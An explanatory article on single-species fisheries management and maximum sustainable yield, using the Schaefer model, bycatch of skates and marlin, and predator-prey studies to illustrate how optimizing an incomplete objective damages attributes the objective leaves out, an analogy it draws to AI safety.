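# Lessons from single-species fisheries management for optimizing incomplete objectives

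## How a fishery is managed to a yield target

Single-species fisheries management means setting catch limits for one fish population at a time, usually to take as much as that population can replace. A stock is a population that is managed as a unit. Its maximum sustainable yield, or MSY, is the largest catch it can supply year after year. International agreements have named MSY as a goal since the 1950s, and managers still derive most of their targets and limits from it.

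The MSY of a cod stock covers only the cod, although the public and its governments also care about the seabirds that eat small fish, the other species caught in the net, and the seabed under the trawl. An incomplete objective is a goal that covers only some of the things its owner cares about, and anything people value that the goal leaves out is an omitted attribute. AI safety researchers have long worried about incomplete objectives, because a system that optimizes hard for a stated goal may damage things that nobody thought to include. Fisheries are useful for studying this problem because the objective fits on one line of algebra, so anyone can check what it leaves out. Governments have also pursued it for decades in many seas, biologists have measured some of the damage, and managers have tried a number of remedies.

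### The Schaefer model

The simplest model of MSY is one that the American biologist Milner Schaefer published in 1954. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, trace it back to the equation with which Verhulst described limited population growth in 1838. Let B be the biomass of the stock, its total weight. A small stock grows at a yearly rate r. As it gets larger, food and space run short, and growth slows until it stops at K, the unfished biomass, which is the weight at which the stock would settle if nobody fished. A fleet removes biomass at a yearly rate F, the fishing rate. The change in biomass is growth minus catch:

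dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB

Suppose the fleet keeps F constant. The stock settles where growth equals catch, which makes the right-hand side zero. Dividing by B leaves r(1 − B/K) = F, and so

B = K(1 − F/r)

Heavier fishing leaves a smaller stock, and at F = r or above the stock eventually disappears. The lasting catch is F times this biomass, or FK(1 − F/r). Plotted against F, it is a parabola that is zero at F = 0 and F = r and highest halfway between. The fishing rate that gives the largest lasting catch, F_MSY, is therefore r/2. The corresponding biomass, B_MSY, is K/2, and the catch is rK/4.

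A stock with r = 0.8 and K = 1,000 tonnes has an F_MSY of 0.4, a B_MSY of 500 tonnes and an MSY of 200 tonnes a year.

| Fishing rate F | Biomass at equilibrium (tonnes) | Lasting catch (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 750 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A fleet with a fishing rate of 0.2 and a fleet with a rate of 0.6 both land 150 tonnes a year, but the heavier fishing leaves a third as many fish in the water. A manager therefore can't tell from catch figures alone whether a fishery is above or below the rate that gives the highest catch.

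Catches are also misleading while a fishery is growing. If a fleet starts fishing an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes at a rate of 0.4, it first catches fish at 400 tonnes a year, twice what the stock can sustain, because it is reducing the biomass to 500 tonnes. Caddy, of the fisheries department of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that each year's catch comes from a bigger stock than that much fishing would leave in the long run, so the sustainable yield looks larger than it is, and the good catches attract more boats. In the fisheries that Caddy tabulated, catches took a decade or so to rise from half of MSY to MSY in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they took about two years, which is less than the lifespan of many of the fish.

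It also matters whether the manager fixes a rate or a tonnage, because a tonnage limit set at MSY is safe only if somebody keeps revising it. Suppose a bad winter cuts the example stock from 500 tonnes to 450, so that it now grows by 198 tonnes a year. A fleet held to a rate of 0.4 takes 180 tonnes, and the stock begins to recover. A fleet with a standing right to 200 tonnes takes slightly more than the stock adds, so the stock grows less the next year and the gap between catch and growth widens.

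Real stocks depart from the parabola. FAO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) put B_MSY at around half of unfished abundance, with variation according to the stock's biology, and Pauly and Froese report that agencies in several major fishing countries have worked with 30–40%. Sidney Holt, one of the founders of modern stock assessment, used to object that no stock has a single MSY, since the figure depends on the size at which the nets begin to catch the fish. These refinements leave the objective just as incomplete, because the model still contains only one population. A predator or a patch of coral can affect the calculation only by changing r, how fast the target species grows, or K, how much of it the water can support, and the calculation leaves out what fishing does to the predator or the coral.

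### From survey to catch limit

Nobody can observe r, K or B directly, so managers estimate them, on a regular schedule in a well-run fishery. They use data from the fishery on landings, discards, the number of boats and the time boats spend at sea. They also use scientific surveys, in which research vessels sample the same areas in the same season over many years and record the age, length, weight and maturity of what they catch. A survey gives an index that should rise and fall with the size of the stock, rather than a count of the fish in it.

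Next comes the stock assessment, in which scientists fit a population model to the data. In Schaefer's version, next year's biomass is this year's biomass plus growth minus the catch C:

B(next year) = B + rB(1 − B/K) − C

The analyst looks for the values of r and K that best explain how the biomass changed from year to year, given the fleet's catch. Pauly and Froese explain that recent versions of this method also separate observation errors from real variation in the stock. This takes a great deal of data. According to FAO, formally assessed stocks supply only about half of the world's catch, and most of them belong to industrial fisheries in developed countries.

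The assessment yields reference points, which are biomasses or fishing rates that serve as targets or limits. The most common are F_MSY and B_MSY. A harvest control rule, a formula fixed in advance, then turns the estimated state of the stock into an allowed catch. A simple rule for the example stock might set the fishing rate at 0.4 when the estimated biomass is at least 500 tonnes, and reduce the rate in proportion to biomass below that. If this year's assessment estimates 400 tonnes, the rule sets a rate of 0.32 and a catch limit of 128 tonnes. A stock of 400 tonnes grows by 192 tonnes a year, so it should gain roughly 64 tonnes before the next assessment. Fleets and ministers can argue about the formula once, before they know whom a cut will hurt, and then apply it.

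Northeast Arctic cod, which Norway and Russia share in the Barents Sea, shows how durable such a rule can be. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which gives scientific advice on North Atlantic stocks, suspended Russian participation in March 2022. Norwegian and Russian scientists have since assessed the cod in their own working group. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026) state in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* that the group kept to the methods settled at ICES and to the agreed harvest control rules, even though Russia left ICES in December 2025. The 2026 round ended in June with a slight increase in the recommended quota, as reported in the Norwegian Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026). The two governments still set the quota itself.

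### How the target entered policy

For much of the nineteenth century, the official view was that sea fisheries needed no management. *The Evolution of Fisheries Management Philosophy* (Nielsen, 1976) describes a British royal commission of 1863, whose members included the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. It heard testimony for three years and concluded that the sea's fish were in effect inexhaustible. Parliament abolished its regulations on sea fishing in 1868. Steam trawlers then made the depletion hard to deny, and by 1900 most people in the field accepted it. They often compared a fishery to savings, where one could live on the interest, the yearly growth, as long as the capital was left alone. The First World War added some evidence, as fishing in the North Sea fell and plaice catches were larger for a few years afterwards.

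The idea of a best intermediate level of fishing was already old in 1949, when W. M. Chapman drew it as a bell-shaped curve in a US State Department magazine. Sustainable yield rose and then fell as fishing grew more intense. Pacific tuna off Central and South America, which the American fleet wanted to catch, belonged on the left of the curve, under "inadequate" fishing, and Alaska salmon, which Japan wanted to catch, belonged on the right, under "excessive" fishing. Pauly and Froese call the curve a rhetorical device and point out that Chapman never gave a reason for its shape. It still became a basis for international negotiations. Schaefer's model supplied a theory for it in 1954.

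The 1958 Law of the Sea Conference in Geneva adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as the objective of international fisheries management. The conference's text uses the word "optimum", but Nielsen notes that the intent was maximum. MSY was then included in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which still governs the oceans.

Between those two dates, in 1977, the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published an epitaph for the concept. He objected that aiming for the exact maximum with uncertain estimates put stocks at too much risk. He also objected that the target did not account for differences in productivity from place to place or for any species other than the one being fished, included the benefits of fishing but not the costs, and was vulnerable to political pressure. Others also thought the goal too narrow. Nielsen reported in 1976 that the profession had begun to praise "optimum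 sustainable yield", which was meant to cover everything society gets from a fishery. Pauly and Froese consider the epitaph premature, arguing that managers had misused MSY and should treat it as a limit.

### Missing the target, and meeting it

Larkin's list includes two objections that discussions of overfishing still tend to confuse. The objection about risk concerns a manager who aims for MSY and misses. The objection about other species applies even to a manager who meets the target exactly. Better surveys and firmer enforcement help with the first problem but not the second, because the objective still leaves out species such as seabirds and corals.

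The collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador is the best-known disaster in fisheries management, and it involved a missed target. According to a Government of Canada paper, the yearly catch was about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950. European fleets with new offshore technology raised it to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. During the 1970s, the international commission then in charge set quotas at what it believed was the most the fleets could catch without depleting the stock. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that the commission had overestimated how abundant the cod were and how fast they grew. Between 1962 and 1977, the harvestable biomass fell by 82%.

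Canadian management later repeated the mistake. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, a report for an association of inshore fishers suggested that the federal fisheries department was overestimating the remaining cod by more than 100%. An internal review confirmed this in 1989 and government scientists recommended halving the quota, but the government ignored them. By 1992 the spawning stock had fallen to 1% of its estimated peak, and on 2 July the fisheries minister closed the fishery.

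Researchers still disagree about how much of the final collapse was due to fishing. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* finds wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the collapse of the early 1990s. George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the department had given too much weight to starvation and environmental change and too little to fishing. The stock has since partly recovered. In June 2026 the department rated it in the "healthy zone" and raised the quota by 55%, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’* (2026). The new quota is 59,000 tonnes, compared with 266,000 in 1988, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*.

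The collapse of northern cod is poor evidence about incomplete objectives, because cod was the one thing the objective covered. A manager who had kept the stock at B_MSY would have avoided overfishing it. But the managers had wrong estimates, and when they got better ones, the government did not act on them. The collapse is therefore strong evidence about bad estimates and weak institutions.

Under perfect management of the example stock, the surveys are accurate, everyone obeys the quota, the biomass stays at 500 tonnes and the fleet lands its 200 tonnes every year. But the same nets may be killing another species faster than it can breed, and the managers could keep meeting their target while that species disappeared. A side effect is a change like this one, which pursuing the objective causes in an attribute the objective omits.

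The most quoted statistic on the world's fisheries, the share of stocks that are overfished, measures only missed targets. The 2026 edition of FAO's report on world fisheries, published in June, puts that share at 37.6%, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share was 35.5% in the previous edition, and FAO's *Indicator 14.4.1* puts it at 10% in 1974. The latest rise calls for some caution because the new edition covers 2,665 stocks, up from about 500, and uses a new method, as the seafood certifier MSC (2026) notes. The number of stocks grew largely because FAO now separately assesses many that it used to group together. The picture is better by weight than by number of stocks because the large and valuable stocks get most of the management. Stocks that FAO considers sustainably fished supplied 72.6% of the landings assessed in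 2023.

Missed targets can become rarer where managers have the money and the legal authority. Of the 522 stocks the US government tracks, the number listed as subject to overfishing fell from 23 to 15 in the latest annual count, a record low (Cooke, 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*).

FAO compares each stock's abundance with the level that can produce that stock's MSY. It classes a stock as sustainable if its abundance is at or above that level, allowing for uncertainty, and as overfished if it is below. The example stock would pass at 500 tonnes regardless of what its fishery did to the seabed, the seabirds or the rest of the catch.

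## Species caught along with the target

Trawls and longlines unintentionally catch animals other than the species their crews are after, known as bycatch. Crews sell some of it and throw the rest back, often dead. A single-species target gives a manager no reason to count these animals.

### One net, one fishing rate

A fleet's fishing rate on a species is F = qE, where E is effort, such as the hours of trawling in a year, and q is catchability, the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Managers can change E, but species of similar size that live on the same ground tend to have similar values of q, so setting effort for one of them also sets the fishing rate for the others. These species may still differ widely in their growth rate, r, and so in how much fishing they can withstand.

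The example stock had an r of 0.8, a K of 1,000 tonnes and an F_MSY of 0.4. Suppose two other species share its waters and have the same K and q, but have r values of 0.5 and 0.3. As before, each settles at K(1 − F/r).

| Growth rate r | The species' own F_MSY | Biomass at F = 0.4 (tonnes) | Biomass at F = 0.15 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (target) | 0.40 | 500 | 813 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 | 700 |
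| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 500 |

At the target's F_MSY, the species with r = 0.5 settles at 20% of its unfished biomass. The slowest-growing species can't replace its losses at any population size, so it dies out. The manager could keep the slowest-growing species at its own B_MSY by cutting the fishing rate to 0.15, but the target's sustainable catch would then fall from 200 tonnes to 122. If the objective is only the target's yield, this cut counts as a loss with no offsetting benefit.

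The slowest species takes decades to disappear. If all three species start out unfished, the target is within 1% of its final biomass after ten years. By then the slowest species is down to 127 tonnes, and it falls to 38 tonnes after twenty years and 13 after thirty. A fleet that caught only this species would probably have stopped fishing, because the catch would no longer have covered the cost of fuel. Here, income from the target species covers the cost of the trip, so fishing continues however rare the other one becomes.

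The example treats the species as independent, which they often aren't. *An evaluation of implementing long-term MSY in ecosystem-based fisheries management* (Zhang, Chen and Ren, 2016) simulated a fish community in which larger fish eat smaller ones. A fishery that caught only its target did little harm to other stocks, but the target collapsed at low fishing rates. With nets that caught many species, the target withstood much heavier fishing and gave higher yields, probably because the nets also removed its predators. Bycatch can therefore raise the yield the manager is trying to maximize, which makes that yield an even worse measure of the harm to other species.

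### Two large skates

Skates are flat relatives of sharks, and the large ones resemble the slowest species in the table. The common skate lays only about 40 eggs every other year and takes 11 years to mature, according to MarLIN's *Common skate (Dipturus batis)*, a page in a British marine life database. Its numbers fall if more than about 38% die each year.

The common skate was once abundant around Britain and Ireland. Brander (1981), in *Disappearance of common skate Raia batis from Irish Sea*, reported its loss from the Irish Sea, where trawlers had long fished for other species. The best evidence that fishing was responsible comes from the North Sea, where trawl catches of the skate began to fall in the 1920s, recovered during the Second World War, when there was little fishing, and fell again in the 1950s. The species had disappeared there by the early 1980s.

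The Irish Sea records are convincing evidence of decline, but they are too sparse to date the loss, measure it well or prove that no skate survived. *Changes in the demersal fish assemblages of British coastal waters* compared surveys from early and late in the twentieth century and found declines in the common skate, white skate and angel shark. According to *A ray of hope* (2023), the next record of a common skate in the main body of the Irish Sea that identified the species was a photograph an angler took in Welsh waters in 2019, more than four decades after biologists had considered it gone.

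The barndoor skate of the northwest Atlantic has a much better record, because a US government survey has towed a trawl through its range every autumn since 1963, apart from an incomplete season in 2020. The Northeast Fisheries Science Center's *2025 Data Update Northeast Skate Complex* (2025) shows that the average weight of barndoor skate per tow fell from 2.40 kg in 1963 to 0.06 kg in 1969. From then until 1998 it never exceeded 0.11 kg, and in eleven of those years it rounded to zero.

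No fishery in Canada targeted the barndoor skate. COSEWIC's *Barndoor skate (Dipturus laevis)* (2010), an assessment by Canada's committee on endangered wildlife, attributes the skate's decline on Georges Bank, a fishing ground east of Cape Cod, mainly to bycatch. The skate collapsed there in the mid-1960s, as landings of other bottom-dwelling fish rose steeply. The committee had to use landings as a stand-in for fishing effort because nobody had recorded how many skates the fleets caught. The skate also vanished from the Scotian Shelf off Nova Scotia, but without a matching rise in landings, so bycatch, the likely cause on Georges Bank, is only a plausible guess there.

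The species then recovered. The survey average reached 0.72 kg per tow in 2002 and 1.91 kg in 2024. The United States banned possession of barndoor skate in 2003, and the New England Fishery Management Council (2016), which plans the region's federal fisheries, later announced that the government considered the stock rebuilt. The council called this a management success, but the average had already risen eightfold between 1998 and 2002, before the ban. A general decline in fishing on the skate's grounds better explains the start of the recovery.

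A ban on possession may achieve little for thorny skate. The species has been under the same kind of ban since 2003, which stops crews from selling the fish, but trawls still catch them. Its survey average has fallen from 5.08 kg per tow in 1963 to 0.15 kg in 2024.

The size of the barndoor skate's decline is less certain than the survey suggests. In 1998 the biologists Casey and Myers warned that the species was close to extinction. A federal official later quoted in Southern Fried Science's *Barndoor skates, once a textbook example of overfishing, have recovered* said they had probably underestimated the population, because the skates lay more eggs than biologists had thought and also live in deeper water. COSEWIC adds that large adults can evade the survey trawl. These corrections change the estimate of how many skates remained, but the survey went from catching them regularly to catching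 almost none for a generation, which is still strong evidence of a collapse.

Weaker data have led to false alarms. A 2005 paper reported that bycatch in shrimp trawls had wiped out 98% of lesser electric rays, which led the International Union for Conservation of Nature to list the species as critically endangered. *Rumors of the lesser electric ray's demise have been greatly exaggerated* (Shiffman, 2017) explains why that conclusion was wrong.

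### White marlin

White marlin is a large Atlantic billfish that anglers prize. Most of those that die in fisheries are caught on longlines (long lines with many baited hooks) set for swordfish and tuna. In 2002, the US fisheries agency found that the American fishery accounted for only about 5% of the deaths and that international longline fleets caught most of the fish as bycatch. It decided that the species had declined greatly but was not yet endangered (NOAA, 2002). The agency reached the same decision in a second review. By then, longline landings had fallen from 1,242 tonnes in 2000 to 610 tonnes in 2004, and the population appeared to be growing (NOAA, 2008).

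The latest assessment, from the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), puts white marlin at 80% of B_MSY and the fishing rate at 19% of F_MSY (ICCAT (2025)). On those numbers, the stock is still overfished but should recover at the current fishing rate.

The scientists had good reasons to doubt the numbers, though. Some fleets' catch rates pointed to a falling population and others to a rising one. The two assessment models disagreed, and the group based its conclusion on only one of them. Reported catches have fallen since 1998, partly because longline fishing has declined, but perhaps also because rules that require or encourage crews to release live marlin have led to underreporting. When the modelers allowed for missing catches, their estimate of the total catch since 1998 rose by around 30%.

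Some of the fish recorded as white marlin were roundscale spearfish, a lookalike species. Scientists confirmed in 2006 that it lives in the same waters. ICCAT's *White marlin* reports that the spearfish makes up an estimated 23–27% of the two species' combined numbers in the western Atlantic, and nobody knows its share in the older records. It is well established that longlines set for other fish kill most of the marlin that die in fisheries, but how many marlin are left is much less certain.

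### Stable totals and vanishing species

Government statistics have often put all skates and rays in one category. This can hide the loss of a species even when the total is accurate. Suppose a port lands 60 tonnes of a large skate and 40 of a small one, and years later lands 5 tonnes of the large one and 95 of the small one. The total is 100 tonnes both times, so a manager who saw only the total would not know that the large skate had almost disappeared.

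In *Fishery Stability, Local Extinctions, and Shifts in Community Structure in Skates*, Dulvy, Metcalfe and colleagues (2000) tested whether this had happened in the northeast Atlantic, where only France generally recorded skate catches by species. They compared surveys that identified species, from a fishery whose combined catch was fairly stable. Two species, the white skate and the long-nosed skate, had disappeared, and the common skate had declined. Three of the other large species had also declined, while two smaller ones had increased and kept up the total. The researchers suggested that the smaller skates benefited as larger skates that ate the same food became scarce. If so, the total was stable partly because the larger skates had declined, and that stability hid their decline.

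Official figures from the Northeast Fisheries Science Center show the same problem in the northeastern United States. The table compares two three-year averages calculated from them.

| | 1999–2001 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Landings of all seven skates (tonnes a year) | 15,683 | 15,745 |
| Winter skate in survey (kg per tow) | 4.47 | 7.22 |
| Barndoor skate in survey (kg per tow) | 0.38 | 1.61 |
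| Thorny skate in survey (kg per tow) | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Landings were almost the same in both periods, although they had risen to about 20,000 tonnes in between, but barndoor skate more than quadrupled and thorny skate fell by two-thirds. The ban on possession explains part of the mismatch, because crews could not legally land either species in the later period. Prices, regulations and technology also affect landings, as the US National Academies pointed out in a 2006 review, so landings would be a poor measure of abundance even if every crew identified its fish correctly.

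Managers still set a single catch limit for all seven skates. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Northeast Skate Complex Fishery Management Plan 2026–2028 Specifications* (2026) explains that historical catch records for individual species were too unreliable to support separate limits. Dealers have had to report landings by species since 2014, but the data still contain errors. In June 2026 the government raised the combined limit by 28%, to 41,282 tonnes (NOAA Fisheries, *2026-2028 Northeast Skate Specifications Final Rule*, 2026), mainly because the survey had found more winter skate. At the time, thorny skate was at 4.9% of its target.

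Even a record that names the species may be wrong. The French ichthyologist Samuel Iglésias examined more than 4,000 "common skates" from fish markets and docks and found that they belonged to two species, each in more danger than the single species was thought to be (Grant, in *Skates on thin ice*). Biologists now call them the blue skate and the flapper skate, as Inland Fisheries Ireland's *Common skate (Dipturus batis)* explains. Older catch records can't show which disappeared first.

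### When a catch limit produces discards

Giving each species its own catch limit protects a species only if the limit reduces the number of fish that die. Suppose the slowest species in the first table is at 500 tonnes, and a manager limits its landings to its own MSY of 75 tonnes a year. The fleet keeps fishing at a rate of 0.4 because it has not yet caught its 200 tonnes of the target. It catches the slow species at a rate of 200 tonnes a year, lands 75 and throws back 125. If all the discarded fish die, the fishing rate on the slow species is still 0.4, and its population still declines toward zero.

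If crews throw back every fish of the slow species and a fraction d of them die, the effective fishing rate is 0.4d. The stock settles at 333 tonnes if half of the discarded fish die, and disappears if more than three-quarters die, even though nobody lands any. For skates, US managers assume that half die unless research has given a better figure for the species and gear. In 2022 the northeastern fleets landed 9,645 tonnes of skates and threw back 20,202 tonnes, of which an estimated 6,424 tonnes died.

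The global total of discarded catch is uncertain. A 2019 FAO assessment put discards at 9.1 million tonnes a year for 2010–2014, about a tenth of the world's marine catch, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 16.1 million. An estimate from the 1990s was 27 million tonnes, roughly a quarter of the catch. The two estimates used different methods, so the difference between them does not measure how far discarding has fallen. Total tonnage is also a poor measure of the harm to particular species. The white marlin and spearfish that fleets reported catching in 2023 weighed 204 tonnes, which would be about 1/45,000 of FAO's discard total.

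*Navigating complexity* (Cao, Shertzer and colleagues, 2026) examines how catch limits relate to discards in the snapper-grouper fishery off the southeastern United States. The fishery's management plan covers 55 species that share the same reefs, and most of these species have never been assessed. Managers rely mainly on size limits, bag limits and quotas for individual species. These rules determine which fish people may keep after catching them, but anglers and commercial crews keep fishing the reefs for whatever is still legal.

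The researchers simulated six of the species, with a recreational and a commercial fleet. Each fleet's effort applied to all six species at once, and the model counted both the fish people kept and the discarded fish that died. A landing limit can miss many of the discard deaths, as the model's settings for red snapper show. Recreational anglers keep 15% of the red snapper they catch, and 23% of those they release near shore die. Out of every 100 fish caught there, anglers take home 15 and about 20 more die after release.

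The simulation ran for 100 years under existing conditions and then for another 100 under each of 16 alternatives, which included cuts in fishing effort, closed areas and rotating closures. Cutting all effort by 75% increased spawning biomass and reduced dead discards, but landings fell. Cutting only recreational effort by 75% raised commercial landings but left anglers worse off. The simulation also tested letting anglers keep more of the fish they would otherwise have to release. Combined with a 25% cut in recreational effort, this raised recreational landings but lowered average spawning biomass; with a 75% cut, it raised both. None of the 16 alternatives increased spawning biomass and landings while reducing dead discards in both fleets.

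These results support controls on fishing effort as a way to reduce waste, but they do not identify a best policy, because the ranking of policies changed when the researchers gave different weights to biomass, landings and discards. The researchers also assumed that boats shut out of one region would not move to another, which could make regional closures look better than they would be in practice. The model includes six species, but none of them eats or competes with another.

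## Effects on predators and prey

Fishing also affects species that aren't caught. Fleets that catch sardines or anchovies take food from larger fish, seabirds, seals and whales. Catching cod or tuna removes predators, so their prey become more common and may then eat or crowd out other species.

### A predator added to the model

The Schaefer model needs one more term and one more equation to include a predator. Let P be the biomass of a predator that eats only the example stock, and let G be the fishing rate on that predator:

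dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB − aPB

dP/dt = P(cB − m − G)

Here a is the rate at which predators eat the prey, c is how much faster the predator population grows for each extra tonne of prey, and m is the predator's natural death rate. The predator population holds steady when B = (m + G)/c and declines if there is less prey than that. The prey population holds steady when aP = r(1 − B/K) − F, so predators eat the growth that the fleet does not catch.

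Suppose r is 0.8 and K is 1,000 tonnes, as before, with m = 0.3 and c = 0.001. An unfished predator then needs 300 tonnes of prey in the water to maintain its numbers. The prey manager ignores the predator and sets F at 0.4, the usual F_MSY. The predator manager assumes that nobody fishes the prey. The long-term predator catch would then be proportional to G(0.7 − G), which is highest at G = 0.35.

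| Fishing rate on prey (F) | Fishing rate on predator (G) | Prey biomass (tonnes) | Predator biomass (% of unfished) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 300 | 29 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 650 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 500 | 0 |

The predator survives either fishery alone but not both. Once crews are catching the predator, it needs 650 tonnes of prey to replace its losses, but the prey fishery leaves only 500.

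If crews fish only the prey, its biomass settles at the same 300 tonnes as before. The fleet lands 120 tonnes a year that predators used to eat, and the predators decline until they eat that much less. A survey of the prey would show no lasting change, even though the predators had lost 71% of their biomass.

Real predators usually eat several species, and a predator that can switch to other food will lose less than this. Much of the scientific dispute about fishing for prey species is about how often predators can switch.

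### Every species at its own MSY

Walters, Christensen and colleagues (2005), in *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment*, tried a similar experiment on models of real seas. They used Ecosim, software that tracks biomass as it moves through a food web and into the catch. Their models, fitted to long records from a wide variety of ecosystems, could reproduce the responses of many species to past fishing. When they simulated fishing every species at its single-species MSY rate, ecosystem structure generally deteriorated severely, and top predators in particular disappeared.

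The MSY rate for a top predator is based on a constant supply of prey, but other fleets will reduce that supply by fishing the prey at their own MSY rates. Fishing therefore harms the predator both directly and by reducing its food. Walters and colleagues took their results as support for managers' long-standing practice of protecting at least some small species because larger fish eat them.

The error can be large and can go in either direction. BCcampus's *Tutorial* (2023), an exercise in an online textbook on Ecosim, uses the same method on a teaching model called Anchovy Bay. If the other species are held at their current numbers, the estimated MSY of shrimp is about four times what it is when they can respond, because the calculation leaves out competition between the fishery and the shrimp's predators. For anchovy, the estimate with other species held constant is less than half of the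 estimate when they can respond, and for cod the two are almost equal. These figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real bay.

This problem affected policy in the North Sea. At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development, governments promised to restore stocks to levels that can produce MSY. The European Commission aimed to do so by 2015, managing each stock independently. *Mixed-fishery or ecosystem conundrum?* used an ecosystem model to test this goal for cod, haddock and whiting, which the same fleets catch. The three stocks could not all produce their single-species MSYs at once. The trade-offs depended mainly on whiting, which responded in contradictory ways.

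The three species' individual targets were incompatible even without considering seabirds or corals. More accurate single-species assessments would not have helped, because the error was treating the stocks as independent. Pauly and Froese, who defend MSY, accept that a fishery for several species can't obtain the sum of their separate MSYs, and they give cod and sprat in the central Baltic as another case where predation prevents this.

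A single target for the total catch would not necessarily protect predators either. Eddy, Araújo and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of lobster fisheries management in New Zealand and Nova Scotia*, modeled Cook Strait in New Zealand and the western Scotian Shelf off Nova Scotia. They estimated an MSY rate for each fished group separately and then applied all the rates at once. In both places the total catch was larger than the sum of the separate MSYs, which suggests that Pauly and Froese's rule does not hold for total tonnage everywhere. When the researchers searched for the fishing rates that maximized the total catch, it rose further, but sharks, large predators and lobster collapsed on the Scotian Shelf.

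The National Research Council's *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (2006) gives a likely reason: with fewer large predators, more of the smaller fish survive for fleets to catch. An objective that counts only tonnes landed therefore gives managers an incentive to remove predators. Eddy and colleagues recommend treating the multispecies maximum as a limit instead of a target.

### How much prey do predators need?

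Forage fish are small schooling fish, such as anchovies, sardines and herring, that many larger animals eat. Smith, Brown and colleagues (2011) report in *Impacts of Fishing Low-Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems* that these fish account for over 30% of the world's fish landings, and that most of that becomes fishmeal. "Low-trophic level" means near the bottom of the food web, so the study also covered krill.

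The researchers modeled the North Sea and the seas off Peru, South Africa, California and southeast Australia. They used three types of ecosystem model so that the results would not depend on the assumptions of a single type. In each model they chose up to five prey species and depleted them one at a time, by between 0 and 100%. They then compared the biomass of every other group with its level when the prey species was unfished.

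Some groups changed by more than 60% even when fishing had reduced the prey by only a quarter. The changes went in both directions. Seabirds and marine mammals declined more often than they increased, although most of the effects on them were small. Catching the same prey could have large effects in one sea and small effects in another. Off Peru, where anchovy makes up as much as 35% of the biomass of all consumers, catching anchovy had large effects and catching sardine had small ones. Off South Africa, catching sardine had the larger effect. Catching abundant prey species consistently had large effects, while the effects of catching scarcer ones varied.

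In these models, fishing at MSY left about 40% of the prey's unfished biomass. Leaving 75% greatly reduced the effects on other species and lowered the yield by slightly less than 20%. The tradeoff is similar for the example stock, where leaving 75% lowers the yield by a quarter.

Field data on seabirds also suggested that managers should leave more prey in the sea. In *Global Seabird Response to Forage Fish Depletion*, Cury, Boyd and colleagues (2011) compared breeding success with food supply for 14 species in seven ecosystems. According to the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research, the data covered a total of 438 years of observations, in series of 15 to 47 years. When prey fell below about a third of the highest recorded biomass, the birds' breeding success was consistently lower and more variable. This pattern, which the researchers summed up as "one-third for the birds", appeared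 in every ecosystem and species.

A manager who held the example stock at B_MSY, half of its unfished biomass, would probably meet that standard in an average year. But forage fish stocks usually fluctuate widely, and one that averages half of its unfished biomass can fall below one-third in some years.

Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017), in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?*, challenged both studies. They looked at 11 American prey species and found 203 predator-prey pairs in which the prey made up more than a fifth of the predator's diet. For the 50 pairs with adequate records, they tested whether the predator population grew faster when there was more of that prey. The relationship was significantly positive in only four pairs, compared with about one expected by chance.

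This is weak evidence that predators depend on particular prey, but it isn't strong evidence against this either, because in almost half of the pairs the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial benefit from more prey.

The paper's explanations for the weak link are more persuasive than the count. Forage fish abundance can vary a thousandfold for reasons unrelated to fishing, and this variation may outweigh the effect of the catch. In one model, brown pelicans on the US West Coast had a 5.3% probability of falling below half of their natural population with fishing and a 4.5% probability without it. Predators and fleets may also target fish of different sizes. Striped bass in Massachusetts ate menhaden averaging 8.4 cm, while the fishery caught menhaden averaging 28 cm.

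The argument about size holds only if catching adult fish doesn't reduce the number of young. In the simulations by Hilborn and colleagues, fishing had no effect on the supply of small fish when the number of young was independent of the number of adults. When fewer adults produced fewer young, fishing reduced prey of all sizes in most cases. The researchers judged that the data supported independence for five of seven stocks. They conceded that independence must fail at some point, since a stock with no adults has no young, and that stocks often haven't varied enough to show where that point is.

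They also pointed out that half of the data sets in the seabird study measured prey near the nests or the fish that parents brought back, not the whole stock. In Cook Inlet, Alaska, birds generally bred well at two sites and poorly at a third, although all three shared the same fish stock and fishery. Local food matters to breeding birds, but cutting the total catch may not increase it.

Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues (2018) replied in *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators*. Cury and Boyd signed the letter, as did Timothy Essington and Éva Plagányi, who had earlier warned that existing ecosystem models often represented predators in too little detail to answer this question.

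*Evaluating impacts of forage fish abundance on marine predators* (Free, Jensen and Hilborn, 2021) reports a broader test, covering 45 populations of fish, seabirds and mammals in five regions. The researchers took a population model much like Schaefer's and multiplied the predator's growth by exp(θ × prey), where prey abundance is measured relative to its average. A positive θ means the predator does better when prey is plentiful. They found a significantly positive θ for six populations and a significantly negative one for seven. Even among predators that ate little besides forage fish, negative effects were at least as common as positive ones.

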